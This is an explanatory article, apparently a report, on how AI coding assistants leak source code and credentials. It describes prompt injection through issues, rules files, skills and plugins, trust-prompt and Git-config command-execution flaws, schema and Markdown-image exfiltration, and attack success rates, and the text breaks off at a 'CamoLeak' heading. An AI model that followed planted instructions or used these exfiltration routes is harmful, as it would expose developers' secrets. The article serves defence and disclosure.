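# How AI coding assistants leak the code and secrets they can read, and what prevents it

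## What coding assistants read and how data can leave

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to suggest, explain, review or change code. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are among the best known. Programmers run them in a code editor or a terminal, usually on a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their change history. Much of that material is private. A company's repository may contain unreleased products, and the computer around it often holds secrets, meaning credentials such as passwords, API keys and access tokens. An assistant must read some of this to be useful, and it has ways to send text elsewhere. Security researchers use the word exfiltration for moving private data to a place its owner did not agree to.

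### How the context comes together

A language model can read only the parts of a repository that are in its context, the text that a program on the developer's machine assembles for each answer. Microsoft's *Understand context in AI agents*, part of the documentation for the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), lists seven components of the context: the maker's built-in instructions, the user's customisations, the current request, the conversation so far, editor information such as the active file, anything the user attached, and the output of tools. A tool is a function that the program can carry out for the model, such as reading a file or running a command. VS Code also keeps an index of the project for searching code by meaning. It uses the index to locate snippets and adds those to the request, not the whole project.

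*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that follows in OpenAI's Codex. The program sends the context over the internet to a server that runs the model. The server returns either a finished answer or a tool call, which is a request that the program do something, such as list the files in a folder. The program does it, adds the result to the text it sent before, and sends everything again. The cycle repeats until the server returns a reply without a tool call, and one user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

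According to Bolin, Codex sends the conversation history with each request instead of relying on the server to store it. If Codex reads a file that contains a password, it therefore sends the password with every later request until it condenses the history to save space. The condensed version may still contain the password.

With most assistants, the model runs on a provider's machines, though users can point Codex at a different server. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that working on local files does not keep the processing local. It distinguishes requests to the model from the data that tools send to connected services and from the history kept afterwards. Running the model on the user's own computer stops the model requests from leaving, but connected tools and indexing can still use the network. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code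 writes each message and tool result to a plain-text file in the user's home folder, so the computer may hold a second copy of anything the assistant has read.

### From one file to the whole machine

The preview of Copilot released in June 2021 drew only on the file in front of the programmer, according to GitHub (2023). Engineers then let it search the other files open in the editor for passages resembling the code around the cursor. This worked best with a very low bar for what counted as a match, and users accepted 5% more suggestions in relative terms. Including the code after the cursor as well as before it brought another 10%. All this had to fit into about 6,000 characters, perhaps 150 lines of code. By 2023, GitHub was experimenting with searches over entire repositories. Since even a poor match helped more than no match, a company that wanted better suggestions had a reason to let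 its product read more.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates the code completion era to 2020–2022, the chat assistant era to 2022–2024 and the agent era to the years since. A chat assistant can answer questions about a project, and it may gather more than code to do so. GitHub says Copilot can collect repository addresses and file paths, and a path alone can reveal a customer's name. Still, a chat assistant in the strict sense only returns text. The user then has to apply it by hand, as Anthropic notes in its glossary.

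An agent such as Claude Code takes several steps by itself. When started in a project folder, it can read the files there, other files with permission, the recent history of changes, and the output of any command the user could run. It can also operate a browser and connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking assistants to tools and data. With the right connections, one agent can access the source code, the bug tracker and the customer database during the same task.

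Anthropic's phrase "any command you could run" describes the usual arrangement across the industry. The agent normally works under the account of the person who started it, and the operating system treats its commands as that person's. If a developer's terminal can open the key files that log in to the company's servers, so can the agent, even when its task doesn't involve servers. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* adds that credentials apply where the tools run, so an agent on a remote machine has that machine's access.

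Makers use approval prompts and sandboxes (restricted environments that limit which files and networks a program can reach) to control what assistants do, but the coverage has gaps. Codex's sandbox, for instance, applies to its own command-line tool and leaves tools from MCP servers to enforce their own limits. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that an agent's bad output can become a command that runs with the developer's privileges, while a chatbot's stays on the screen, where a reader can reject it.

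### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection makes an agent's inherited permissions matter more. Someone plants instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant has hidden an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview.

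The title makes a comparison with an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases, and carelessly written websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed straight into a query, so visitors could type commands. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one from everything before it, regardless of who wrote each part.

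Programs label the parts of a model's input. Codex, for example, marks its messages with a role, such as system, developer or user, and the roles have an order of priority. But the labels go into the same sequence as everything else, and training only makes the model tend to follow them. David C thinks such methods impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not have. He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf.

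The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, complains that many people confuse it with jailbreaking, in which someone directly persuades a model to say something it should refuse to say. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that this confusion is harmful because developers who do not care whether a chatbot embarrasses its maker conclude that prompt injection does not affect them.

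How easily current models follow planted instructions is in dispute. Willison reports on a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, using the versions of Claude Code and Codex available in July 2026. It covered 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in the mode where the agent runs most actions without asking. That is a large improvement if it holds outside the test. But The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger afterwards got Claude Code, in the same mode, to follow instructions on a web page he had asked it to summarise. Both results can be true, because the test measured resistance to a fixed set of scenarios, while an attacker can keep rewording instructions until something works. Ordinary attempts may now rarely succeed, but nobody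 can yet promise that every attack will fail.

### Three conditions for theft

An agent that follows a stranger's instructions does not necessarily leak anything. Willison's essay sets out what else a thief needs, and its "lethal trifecta" has become a common way to judge whether a given set-up is dangerous:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
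- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data off.

Suppose Ana maintains a calendar program whose code is public, and she asks her agent to review a pull request (a proposed change to the code) from a stranger. The agent fetches the changed lines and the stranger's description of them, opens related files to see whether the change fits, and posts its review as a public comment. The description includes a sentence asking AI reviewers to mention what the next version of the program will be called. Ana has told nobody the name, but it is in a planning note in the same folder.

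The note is the private data, the description is the untrusted content, and the public comment is how the data leaves. The name can appear under the pull request without any malfunction. Ana would have allowed each step by itself, but the stranger's sentence and the contents of the note both end up in the context, the text from which the model writes its review. If the note had held an access token instead of a name, this would have been a theft. The abilities may come from several tools or from one, as in the demonstration against GitHub's official MCP server that Willison discusses in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

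Ana could prevent the leak by giving the agent a copy of the project without her notes. She could also have the review appear only on her own screen, which works as long as the display cannot contact a server, for example by loading an image. She cannot keep the stranger's text away from the agent, because the task requires reading it. Many coding tasks likewise make one condition unavoidable, so the defender has to work on the others. Willison writes that vendors fixed almost all the reported cases promptly, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. He also warns that these fixes do not help people who combine tools from different sources, since no single vendor controls the combination.

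Under a stricter rule, a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Ana's agent would then see only the public code, which is all the stranger can see. It would be safe from this trick, but somewhat worse at reviewing if her notes explain why the code looks as it does.

### Three causes of leaks

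Ana's data can also get out without the stranger, because the company that makes her assistant might collect it. Any assistant with a remote model sends code to a server, and a user accepts that much by using it. It becomes a problem when the software uploads more than the task needs, or when the company keeps or reuses the material in ways the user did not agree to. This concern has come up with Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. Some of this traffic is telemetry, data that a program sends to its maker about its use. Microsoft notes that VS Code's telemetry settings are separate from the AI provider's handling of data, so turning telemetry off does not change what the provider may do with the code it receives.

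The agent might also leak data by mistake. When asked to publish a fix, it could include a settings file containing Ana's mail password and push both to the public repository. Microsoft's documentation warns that an agent with network access can take actions that are hard to reverse "even without malicious intent", such as pushing code to a remote repository. Willison also distinguishes accidents from injection, and says he worries more about injection.

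His three conditions describe only the outsider's attack. Collection by the maker and careless publication both require private data and a way to send it out, but neither requires untrusted text. A filter for planted instructions therefore doesn't help when the agent leaks data by mistake. Blocking unknown network destinations may keep data from reaching an attacker's server, but it does little about over-collection if the extra files go to the same server that the assistant needs in order to work.

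### Demonstrations, incidents and their labels

Public reports of such leaks mix demonstrations with incidents. In a demonstration, researchers attack their own systems or those of people who consented. In an incident, real users' data is exposed or obtained by someone else. Most public knowledge about prompt injection in assistants comes from demonstrations. A good demonstration proves that an attack worked on a particular version of a product on a particular day, but not how often criminals use it. A lack of known incidents is only weak evidence that they are rare, because a theft that looks like an ordinary comment or web request may go unnoticed.

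Many of these reports carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies a flaw in a specific piece of software on a public list. NIST, the US standards institute, explains the procedure in *CVEs and the NVD Process* (the NVD is its National Vulnerability Database). The finder of a flaw applies for a number to the MITRE corporation, which maintains the list, or to one of the vendors and research groups that may also assign numbers. A vendor that contests the finding can have the entry tagged as disputed. A CVE number therefore means that a flaw has gone through this process, not that anyone has exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. If a company collects too much data on purpose, the resulting leak will not get a CVE number, because the cause is the company's policy rather than a software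 flaw.

The score often listed beside the number comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It runs from 0 to 10, and in the current versions 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". The base score reflects the flaw's own characteristics, not the likelihood of an attack on a particular company. Missing information can also raise the score, because NVD analysts assume the worst where a vendor withholds details and give a flaw with no published details a 10.0.

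It also matters who scored a CVE, because the scorer is sometimes the vendor of the flawed product. NIST used to add its own score to every entry. After submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely score CVEs that the submitter had already scored.

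## How outsiders gain influence over an assistant

In the example of Ana's calendar program, a stranger steered her agent with one sentence in a pull request. This attack, called prompt injection, works only if the model follows the planted text. An outsider can also plant settings, which the program running the model applies directly. A model that is better at resisting planted text doesn't protect against settings that take effect before the program contacts the model.

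### Where planted text goes unnoticed

An outsider can plant text without access to the developer's computer. In most public projects on GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request), propose a change, or comment on other people's. An agent that works on the issue may fetch the whole thread. GitHub's formatted view hides HTML comments (notes in a web page's markup), but the raw text the agent receives can still contain them. CamoLeak, a demonstrated attack on GitHub Copilot Chat, relied on such hidden comments. Liu and colleagues also mention text hidden in invisible Unicode characters, and a flaw in the editor Windsurf that let an outsider put instructions in a file name.

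Other planted text is visible, but developers have little reason to read it closely. Many projects contain a rules file, which tells the assistant what conventions to follow, and programmers copy these files from one another. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drew on a public collection of rules for Cursor with more than 33,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks. The assistant loads a rules file as guidance, so an instruction planted there looks like one the model should follow. Pillar Security describes a real campaign against build pipelines in which the attacker replaced one project's instruction file, but Claude Code did not follow the new version.

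Users sometimes give the assistant the planted text themselves. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied assistants that let users attach a file, folder or web address to a request. These programs pass the attachment to the model as a message before the user's own. In Unit 42's simulation, a user attached posts collected from the social network X and asked for code to analyse them. One post contained instructions, and the assistant's code included a function that would fetch commands from an attacker's server and run them. The function was disguised as a step for downloading more data.

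The assistant in this simulation only returned text, so the attack still depended on the user running the code. Unit 42 expects many people to run it just to check that it works. It advises users to examine attachments and review code first, which is sensible, but an attachment with several thousand posts is hard to examine.

The text of a shared skill can also change after someone has checked it. A skill is a text file with instructions for a certain kind of task, and the agent follows them with the user's permissions. According to Liu and colleagues, publishing one requires only the file and a week-old GitHub account. They cite the security firm Snyk, which scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries and found critical security problems in 13.4%, including credential theft and exfiltration.

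*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a harmless-looking skill that a security firm got into popular marketplaces. The skill's file linked to further instructions on a web page, which the firm changed after the skill had passed every check. Hoppe cautions that the account comes from a company that sells security products, and he marks which parts he could confirm from traces on GitHub. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* recounts what looks like the same experiment and says that the firm gained control of more than 26,000 agents. If that is right, the case is hard to classify as either a research demonstration or a real attack, because researchers ran it but the agents apparently belonged to strangers.

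### How often planted text worked in 2025

For *Your AI, My Shell* (September 2025), Liu and colleagues wrote 314 payloads, which are planted instructions to carry out a hostile action. The payloads covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In each test, a script opened one of five open-source projects with a rules file that contained one payload. The script then prompted the editor to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does) and logged every command the editor ran. The researchers had turned on automatic approval, so the editor ran commands without waiting for confirmation.

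They tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102. On one TypeScript project, they compared five combinations of editor and model:

| Editor | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Auto mode (the editor picks the model) | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

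Across all five projects, attacks on Cursor's Auto mode succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time. The program around the model evidently matters, since attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded almost twice as often in Cursor as in Copilot. The researchers recorded commands and changed files but not the steps in between, so they can't explain the difference.

Of the study's eleven categories, credential access and exfiltration matter most for the theft of secrets. In Auto mode, 68.2% of credential access attempts and 55.6% of exfiltration attempts succeeded. The exfiltration figure is uncertain because it is based on nine payloads per project, of which between two and seven worked. Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant combination overall, still followed 11 of 14 instructions to look for unprotected credentials in places such as files and command histories. Searching files is a large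 part of a coding agent's normal work, which may be why these requests succeeded.

This study counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command matching the hostile one, whether or not any data reached an attacker. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 339 results by hand and concluded that 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the intended action in full. In most failures, the editor ran no commands or only ordinary ones. It rarely started a hostile action without finishing it.

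The attacker's wording made a large difference. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, weaker framing around the same instructions cut successes to one or zero. The user's wording hardly mattered, and between 15 and 19 payloads succeeded for each of five requests. The payloads were blunt, and a real attacker could disguise them better.

Automatic approval probably made the results worse than a cautious user would see, but approval prompts would not have stopped every attack. In one variant, the payload told the editor to put the hostile commands into the project's own code, and 277 of 314 attempts produced a file containing such commands. A developer who later starts the program also runs those commands, without thinking of it as approving them.

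### Whether newer models resist better

A 2026 magazine article by Liu and colleagues restates the 2025 tests, with the same versions and models and no new success rates. The evidence on newer models therefore comes from other sources.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examines hidden text on GitHub that addresses AI agents. The researchers replayed 43 real attacks against five then-current models, with simulated tools and one response per attack. Four models never carried out an injected instruction. The fifth, a small and fast one, carried one out in 8 cases, mostly when its role was to sort incoming issues. In four of these cases it only applied the labels the attacker wanted, which is much less harmful than stealing a password. But small models are cheap and fast, so they are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue.

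Models that resisted the injection sometimes failed to do the task. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16. An outsider who can't steer such an agent may still stop it from working. Claude Haiku 5.5 failed to answer only once, and in 12 runs it finished the legitimate task and pointed out the injection. Removing HTML comments before the text reached the model eliminated the threat in this test, but it would also remove the hidden instructions that some projects use for good reasons.

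These results look far better than the 41% to 84% from 2025, but the two studies measured different things. One used hidden comments that outsiders had actually posted. In the other, researchers inserted instructions for a wide range of hostile actions into existing public rules files.

Results for text inside a repository are more mixed. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) compares several agents on poisoned repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant, and attacks succeeded most often against Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, attacks succeeded most often and the agent warned the user least often. Liu and colleagues saw no such effect of the user's request in 2025, perhaps because Cursor found and loaded their rules file whatever the request was.

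Instruction files may remain a weak spot because agents are supposed to follow them. According to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, the firm Forever Security tested a web page that saved such a file to the user's computer without a click. Codex followed the file in over 90% of tries and Claude Code in about half.

The larger recent models seem to resist strangers' comments much better than the models of 2025 resisted planted rules. It is less clear how well they resist a file that claims to come from the project's owner.

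### Settings that take effect before the user agrees

Claude Code lets a team keep shared settings in the repository, so everyone who downloads the project gets the same setup. Anyone who can add a file to the repository can therefore change how the program behaves on other people's machines. To guard against this, Claude Code shows a trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Check Point found in this arrangement.

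The first concerned hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as to tidy up a file after each edit. According to the trust prompt, Claude Code might execute files with the user's permission. The researchers took this to mean that Claude Code would ask again before running anything, as it does for other commands. But a hook from the repository ran as soon as they accepted the prompt. Their hook only opened the calculator, but it could have run any command. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

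The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, involved MCP servers, which Claude Code starts by running a command. By then Anthropic had added a dialogue that mentioned these commands, but a repository could include settings that approved its own servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the calculator opened on top of the trust prompt before anyone could answer it. Anthropic changed the program so that these servers can't start without the user's approval, even if the repository's settings approve them.

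The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, directly exposed the user's API key. One setting determines which server Claude Code contacts to reach the model, and a repository could change it. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt, and each contained the full key. A user who opened a malicious repository could therefore lose the key even if they then chose not to trust it. Anthropic fixed this by holding all such requests until the user agrees to trust the repository.

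A thief could use the key to run up charges on the victim's account. The researchers showed that the key also gave access to files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. The service blocked direct downloads of those files, but the researchers got around this by having Claude copy them.

None of these attacks required a model to follow a planted instruction. The private data at risk was the key, which would have leaked in the kind of request Claude Code routinely makes, but sent to a different server. Check Point reported the three flaws between July and October 2025, Anthropic had fixed them all by the end of December, and Check Point published its findings in February 2026. It presents the work as a demonstration and reports no victims.

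The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) describes eight similar flaws that Manifold Security has since disclosed in seven agents under the name GitSpawn. Git, the program that records a project's history, keeps settings in each repository, and one of these can name a command for Git to run during routine checks. Agents perform these checks in the background to see which files have changed. A command planted in that setting runs outside the agent's sandbox with all the user's privileges. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, this happened before the user had accepted the trust prompt, and in Qwen Code before the user had logged in.

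GitSpawn works only if the victim receives the project as a complete folder, for example in an archive or on a USB stick, because cloning a repository (the normal way to download it with Git) does not copy these settings. When Manifold published on September 2, 2026, fixes existed for goose, Cursor and one of the two routes in Claude Code. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and the other Claude Code route were still vulnerable. OpenAI had fixed the same type of flaw in Codex and published three CVEs.

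Fixes of this kind can also lapse. The firm Sonar had reported that Anthropic stopped running such a check before the trust prompt in November 2025. Manifold found that a version from June 2026 again ran the check before the prompt.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes another, related Manifold finding, in which cloning a repository was enough to let it run any command through Cursor's command-line agent before the trust prompt. The commands ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had switched it on. Cursor fixed the early execution within three days, then closed the report as "informative", a label for findings with no security impact. It published no advisory, so users on the old version would have had no notice from Cursor that updating was urgent.

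### Harmless features that an agent can misuse

Planted text and program features can also work together. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December on IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found over six months. An IDE (integrated development environment) is a code editor with tools for building and testing programs. The flaws, 24 of which have CVE numbers, affected Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Kiro, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, among others. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains worked on every AI editor he tested.

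The chains start with prompt injection, so the model has to follow a planted instruction, unlike in the Check Point cases. The remaining steps use features that editors had long before AI. One example uses JSON, a common format for settings and data. A JSON file can refer to a schema, a separate document that defines which entries the file may contain, and many editors download the schema automatically to check the file for mistakes.

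In Marzouk's attack, the planted text leads the assistant to read a private file and then write a JSON file that refers to a schema on the attacker's server, with the private data in the schema's web address. When the editor requests the schema, the data arrives in the attacker's server log. The assistant never uses a web tool, so a rule that blocks internet access for the assistant but not the editor would not prevent the leak. A developer who approves each edit might notice the odd address.

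According to Marzouk, makers had treated the old features as safe because they had been there for years. Automatic schema downloads were fairly harmless as long as a person wrote the files, but they became a way to leak data once an assistant that reads strangers' text could write those files too.

Copilot had a similar flaw, according to Liu and colleagues. Instructions hidden in source files could get it to change the editor's settings and turn on automatic approval for commands. It could then run commands without asking the user for permission.

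### Ordinary setup steps

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, June 25, 2026) describes an attack that used neither hidden text nor unusual settings. The researchers, who work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI systems, asked Claude Code to get a freshly downloaded project running. While following the project's normal-looking setup notes, the agent ran into an error, and the error message named the setup step that would fix it. When the agent took that step, a script fetched a command from outside the repository and ran it. The command gave the attacker control of a command line on the developer's machine, while the screen reported that the setup was complete.

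The repository never contained the hostile command, so neither a reviewer nor a scanner could find it there. The attacker could also replace the command at any time without leaving a trace in the project's history. From that command line, the attacker could reach every secret in the developer's environment, including cloud keys and GitHub tokens.

Hall and Engelbrecht call this indirect prompt injection. The label is debatable, because the agent did what its user had asked, and a person following the same notes would have run the same script. Attackers have long targeted programmers this way. Delegating the whole setup to an agent mainly removes a chance to notice the attack, because the user sees only the result and never has to type the command, which might have made them wonder what the script does.

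The article does not report a fix by Anthropic, and it isn't obvious what a complete fix would be, because downloading and running other people's code is a normal part of setting up a project. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user what a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything they fetch. That would help an attentive user with a short script, but a large project can run thousands of lines during installation.

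### Plugins that change after review

Plugins extend an agent with skills, commands, hooks and connections to other services. Red Hat (2026) points out that a skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server. The user approves only the installation, not each step, and every part inherits the user's full permissions. If the installer fetches the newest version, a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

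Marketplaces responded with pinning. They review one exact version of a plugin and record its fingerprint, and the agent is supposed to install only that version. AIR reported on September 17, 2026 that four agents asked for the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report a clean installation. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* almost certainly covers the same flaw, since it names the same four products and lists AIR among its keywords.

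A substituted plugin runs with the employee's access, so it can read source code, internal systems and customer data without any further trick. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim only needs to have a reviewed plugin from a trusted marketplace. The attacker must control that plugin's repository, either as a dishonest author or by taking over an honest author's project. Such takeovers seem feasible, since AIR says an earlier investigation of its own involved 925 hijacked skills. AIR has an interest in making open marketplaces look dangerous, because it sells a marketplace for add-ons and says its customers were safe.

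The fix is for the agent to compare what it has installed with the pinned version and stop if they differ. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added a fix in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not shipped one for Copilot by September 21. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it is retiring the product, so the remaining users can either switch or avoid plugins.

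### Opening only what one trusts

Trust prompts leave the decision to the developer. In the simplest version of this approach, users should open only repositories they trust and are responsible for what happens after they accept. Anthropic's response to the hooks flaw, a clearer warning, fits this approach, and Marzouk also recommends using AI editors only with trusted projects and files. The approach is defensible because build scripts and tests could run arbitrary code long before AI, and no program can reliably tell a useful script from a hostile one. Teams also want their shared settings to work without a series of questions.

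But programmers often open a project because they don't know it yet, such as when they try out a library, follow a tutorial, or look at the sample code in a stranger's bug report. Hall and Engelbrecht note that a link in a job advertisement or a chat message would be enough to spread their repository. Reading the code first would help programmers decide whether to trust it, but many would now ask an agent to read it for them. To do that, they have to open the folder with the agent, so they face the trust prompt before they have the information they need to answer it.

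Even a well-known repository contains work by people its users have never met. Donenfeld and Vanunu describe two ways an attacker could add a hostile settings file: through a pull request that also makes a useful change, or through one employee's account with access to a company repository. Reviewers tend to treat settings as harmless and check them less strictly than code. A developer who has already trusted the folder may receive the hostile file in a later update.

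The prompt can't protect anyone if commands run before it appears, as happened in several of the cases above. Vendors are responsible for fixing this, and they mostly have. The prompt also doesn't protect against text that arrives later. Ana has good reason to trust her own calendar project, but her agent will still read whatever strangers write in the project's issues and pull requests.

Accepting a trust prompt is best understood as letting the project run code on one's computer. Someone who only wants to look at the project can first read its files on GitHub's website, including the folders that hold the assistant's settings, as Donenfeld and Vanunu advise. This would have exposed the settings used in their demonstrations but not the hostile command in 0DIN's, although a careful reader might have asked why a setup script runs something it has just fetched from the internet.

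## Leaks through rendered images and links

Even if Ana reads her agent's review only on her own screen, displaying it can leak the name of her next version. Many chat windows format the model's text, and some formatting involves sending a request over the internet.

### Why displaying an answer can send data

Models usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. A Markdown image consists mainly of a web address. To show the image, the chat window requests it from the server at that address, and the server receives the full address, including any text after the site's name. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these addresses. If planted instructions get a model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends in private text, that text ends up in the attacker's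 log when the chat window requests the image, as in Marzouk's schema attack. This works even if the image is invisible.

The chat window supplies the last of Willison's three conditions for theft, a way out for the data. The model needs no web tool or permission to run commands, because it only writes an answer. In *Another Day, Another Leak*, the security firm VerSprite showed that CodeGPT, a VS Code extension with no built-in tool for fetching web content, could still leak data through the images in its answers.

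An image loads as soon as the answer appears, sending any private text contained in its address. A link can carry the same text, but it normally sends nothing until the user clicks it. Before clicking, the user has a chance to notice a strange address, though a harmless-looking label often hides it.

Whether a link needs a click to leak data depends on the program that shows the answer. PromptArmor, another security firm, points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of the links in a message, which sends the same kind of request as a click. If an agent reports to its user through such an app, a link can leak data as quickly as an image.

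### The 2024 flaw in Copilot Chat

The problem is older than most coding agents. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who later got Claude Code to follow instructions on a web page, reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, he recalls that Microsoft fixed its Bing chatbot in May 2023. OpenAI added a first protection to ChatGPT that December.

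In February 2024, Rehberger reported the same flaw in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes how he put instructions into a source file and had Copilot explain the code. Copilot's answer included an image whose address contained details from the conversation, and the editor sent those details to Rehberger's server when it loaded the image. GitHub replied in March that it already knew of the bug, and it confirmed a fix on June 12.

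Accounts of the fix differ. Rehberger observed that Copilot Chat no longer seemed to display Markdown images at all. Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, wrote that GitHub had disabled images from untrusted domains. An undated summary of a Copilot bug report, copied in Vulners' *GitHub*, supports Willison's account, but it may concern a different report. According to that summary, users also now see a warning about links. If only untrusted domains are blocked, data can still leak through any trusted domain that forwards it.

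Willison concluded from the case that any chat program has this vulnerability if it handles both private and untrusted data and displays Markdown images. He had already seen the vulnerability in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

### GitLab Duo

Rehberger's demonstration took only what was already in the conversation. A year later, in May 2025, the security company Legit Security showed that GitLab Duo, the assistant on the code-hosting site GitLab, could also fetch private material the user had never mentioned.

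Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* reports that Duo followed instructions everywhere the researchers tried: source code, commit messages (the notes that accompany changes), and the descriptions and comments of issues and merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). The researchers could hide the instructions from people by writing them in white text or invisible characters.

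Duo works with the permissions of the person who asks. In the main test, the researchers hid instructions in the code of a public project, and a user with access to a private iPhone app asked Duo an ordinary question about the public code. Duo looked up recent changes to the private app and encoded them in an image address in its answer. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the researchers. The researchers write that confidential issues could leak in the same way.

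Duo filtered its answers for dangerous content, but it displayed them line by line as they arrived. The browser could therefore treat text as part of the page's markup before enough of the answer had arrived for the program to recognise that text as, say, a code sample. The filter was well respected and removed scripts, the usual danger on web pages, but by default it let images, forms and links through.

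Legit Security reported the flaw on February 12, 2025. GitLab changed Duo so that it no longer displays images or forms that point to domains outside gitlab.com, and confirmed that it had addressed both the display problem and the prompt injection. The display change is easier to rely on because it works even if someone finds a new way to word injected instructions so that Duo follows them. It still depends on the assumption that nothing under gitlab.com forwards requests to outsiders. Nobody has reported that anything does, but GitHub had relied on a similar assumption.

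### How GitHub had restricted images

GitHub lets strangers post formatted text, so it has long had to guard against attackers posting markup that its filters miss. GitHub (2016) describes one such attack, in which the attacker adds an image whose address lacks its closing quotation mark. The browser treats the text that follows on the page as part of the address and sends that text to the attacker's server.

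GitHub's main protection is a content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends with each page and the browser enforces. For each type of content, such as scripts or images, the policy lists the domains the page may load it from. GitHub's first policy, from 2013, allowed images from anywhere. By 2016, it allowed images only from GitHub's own domains and a few outside services, including Google Analytics, which counts visits to websites, and Gravatar, which supplies profile pictures.

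GitHub then asked the security firm Cure53 what an attacker could still do, and Cure53 found ways to get data out through both Google Analytics and Gravatar (GitHub, 2017). An attacker could open a Google Analytics account and write an image address containing any text, which Google Analytics would record in that account. A Gravatar address could specify a fallback image for users without a picture, and Gravatar would fetch it from any server listed in the address. In both cases, the browser contacted only an approved domain, which passed the data on to the attacker.

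GitHub removed both services from its list of image sources. It now loads profile pictures through Camo, its own proxy server, which fetches images from other sites and delivers them to the reader. GitHub had introduced Camo to avoid browser warnings about unencrypted images. GitHub's *Proxying User Images* (2014) announced that Camo would also handle encrypted images, so that outside sites would no longer receive information about the reader's browser.

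If the proxy fetched any address, attackers could easily have used it to relay stolen data, so Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. GitHub calculates the signature from the complete original address using a secret key, and changing even one character of the address makes the signature invalid. GitHub reasoned that attackers could not get a signature for an address containing stolen text, because they would need to know the text beforehand.

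This was sound for the attacks GitHub had in mind. When an image tag is missing a closing quotation mark, the browser just treats the text that follows as part of the image's address. The policy also blocked outside scripts, so attackers couldn't plant anything on a page that would read the private text and react to it. Later, attackers could use Copilot Chat to read that text and act on what it contained.

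### CamoLeak

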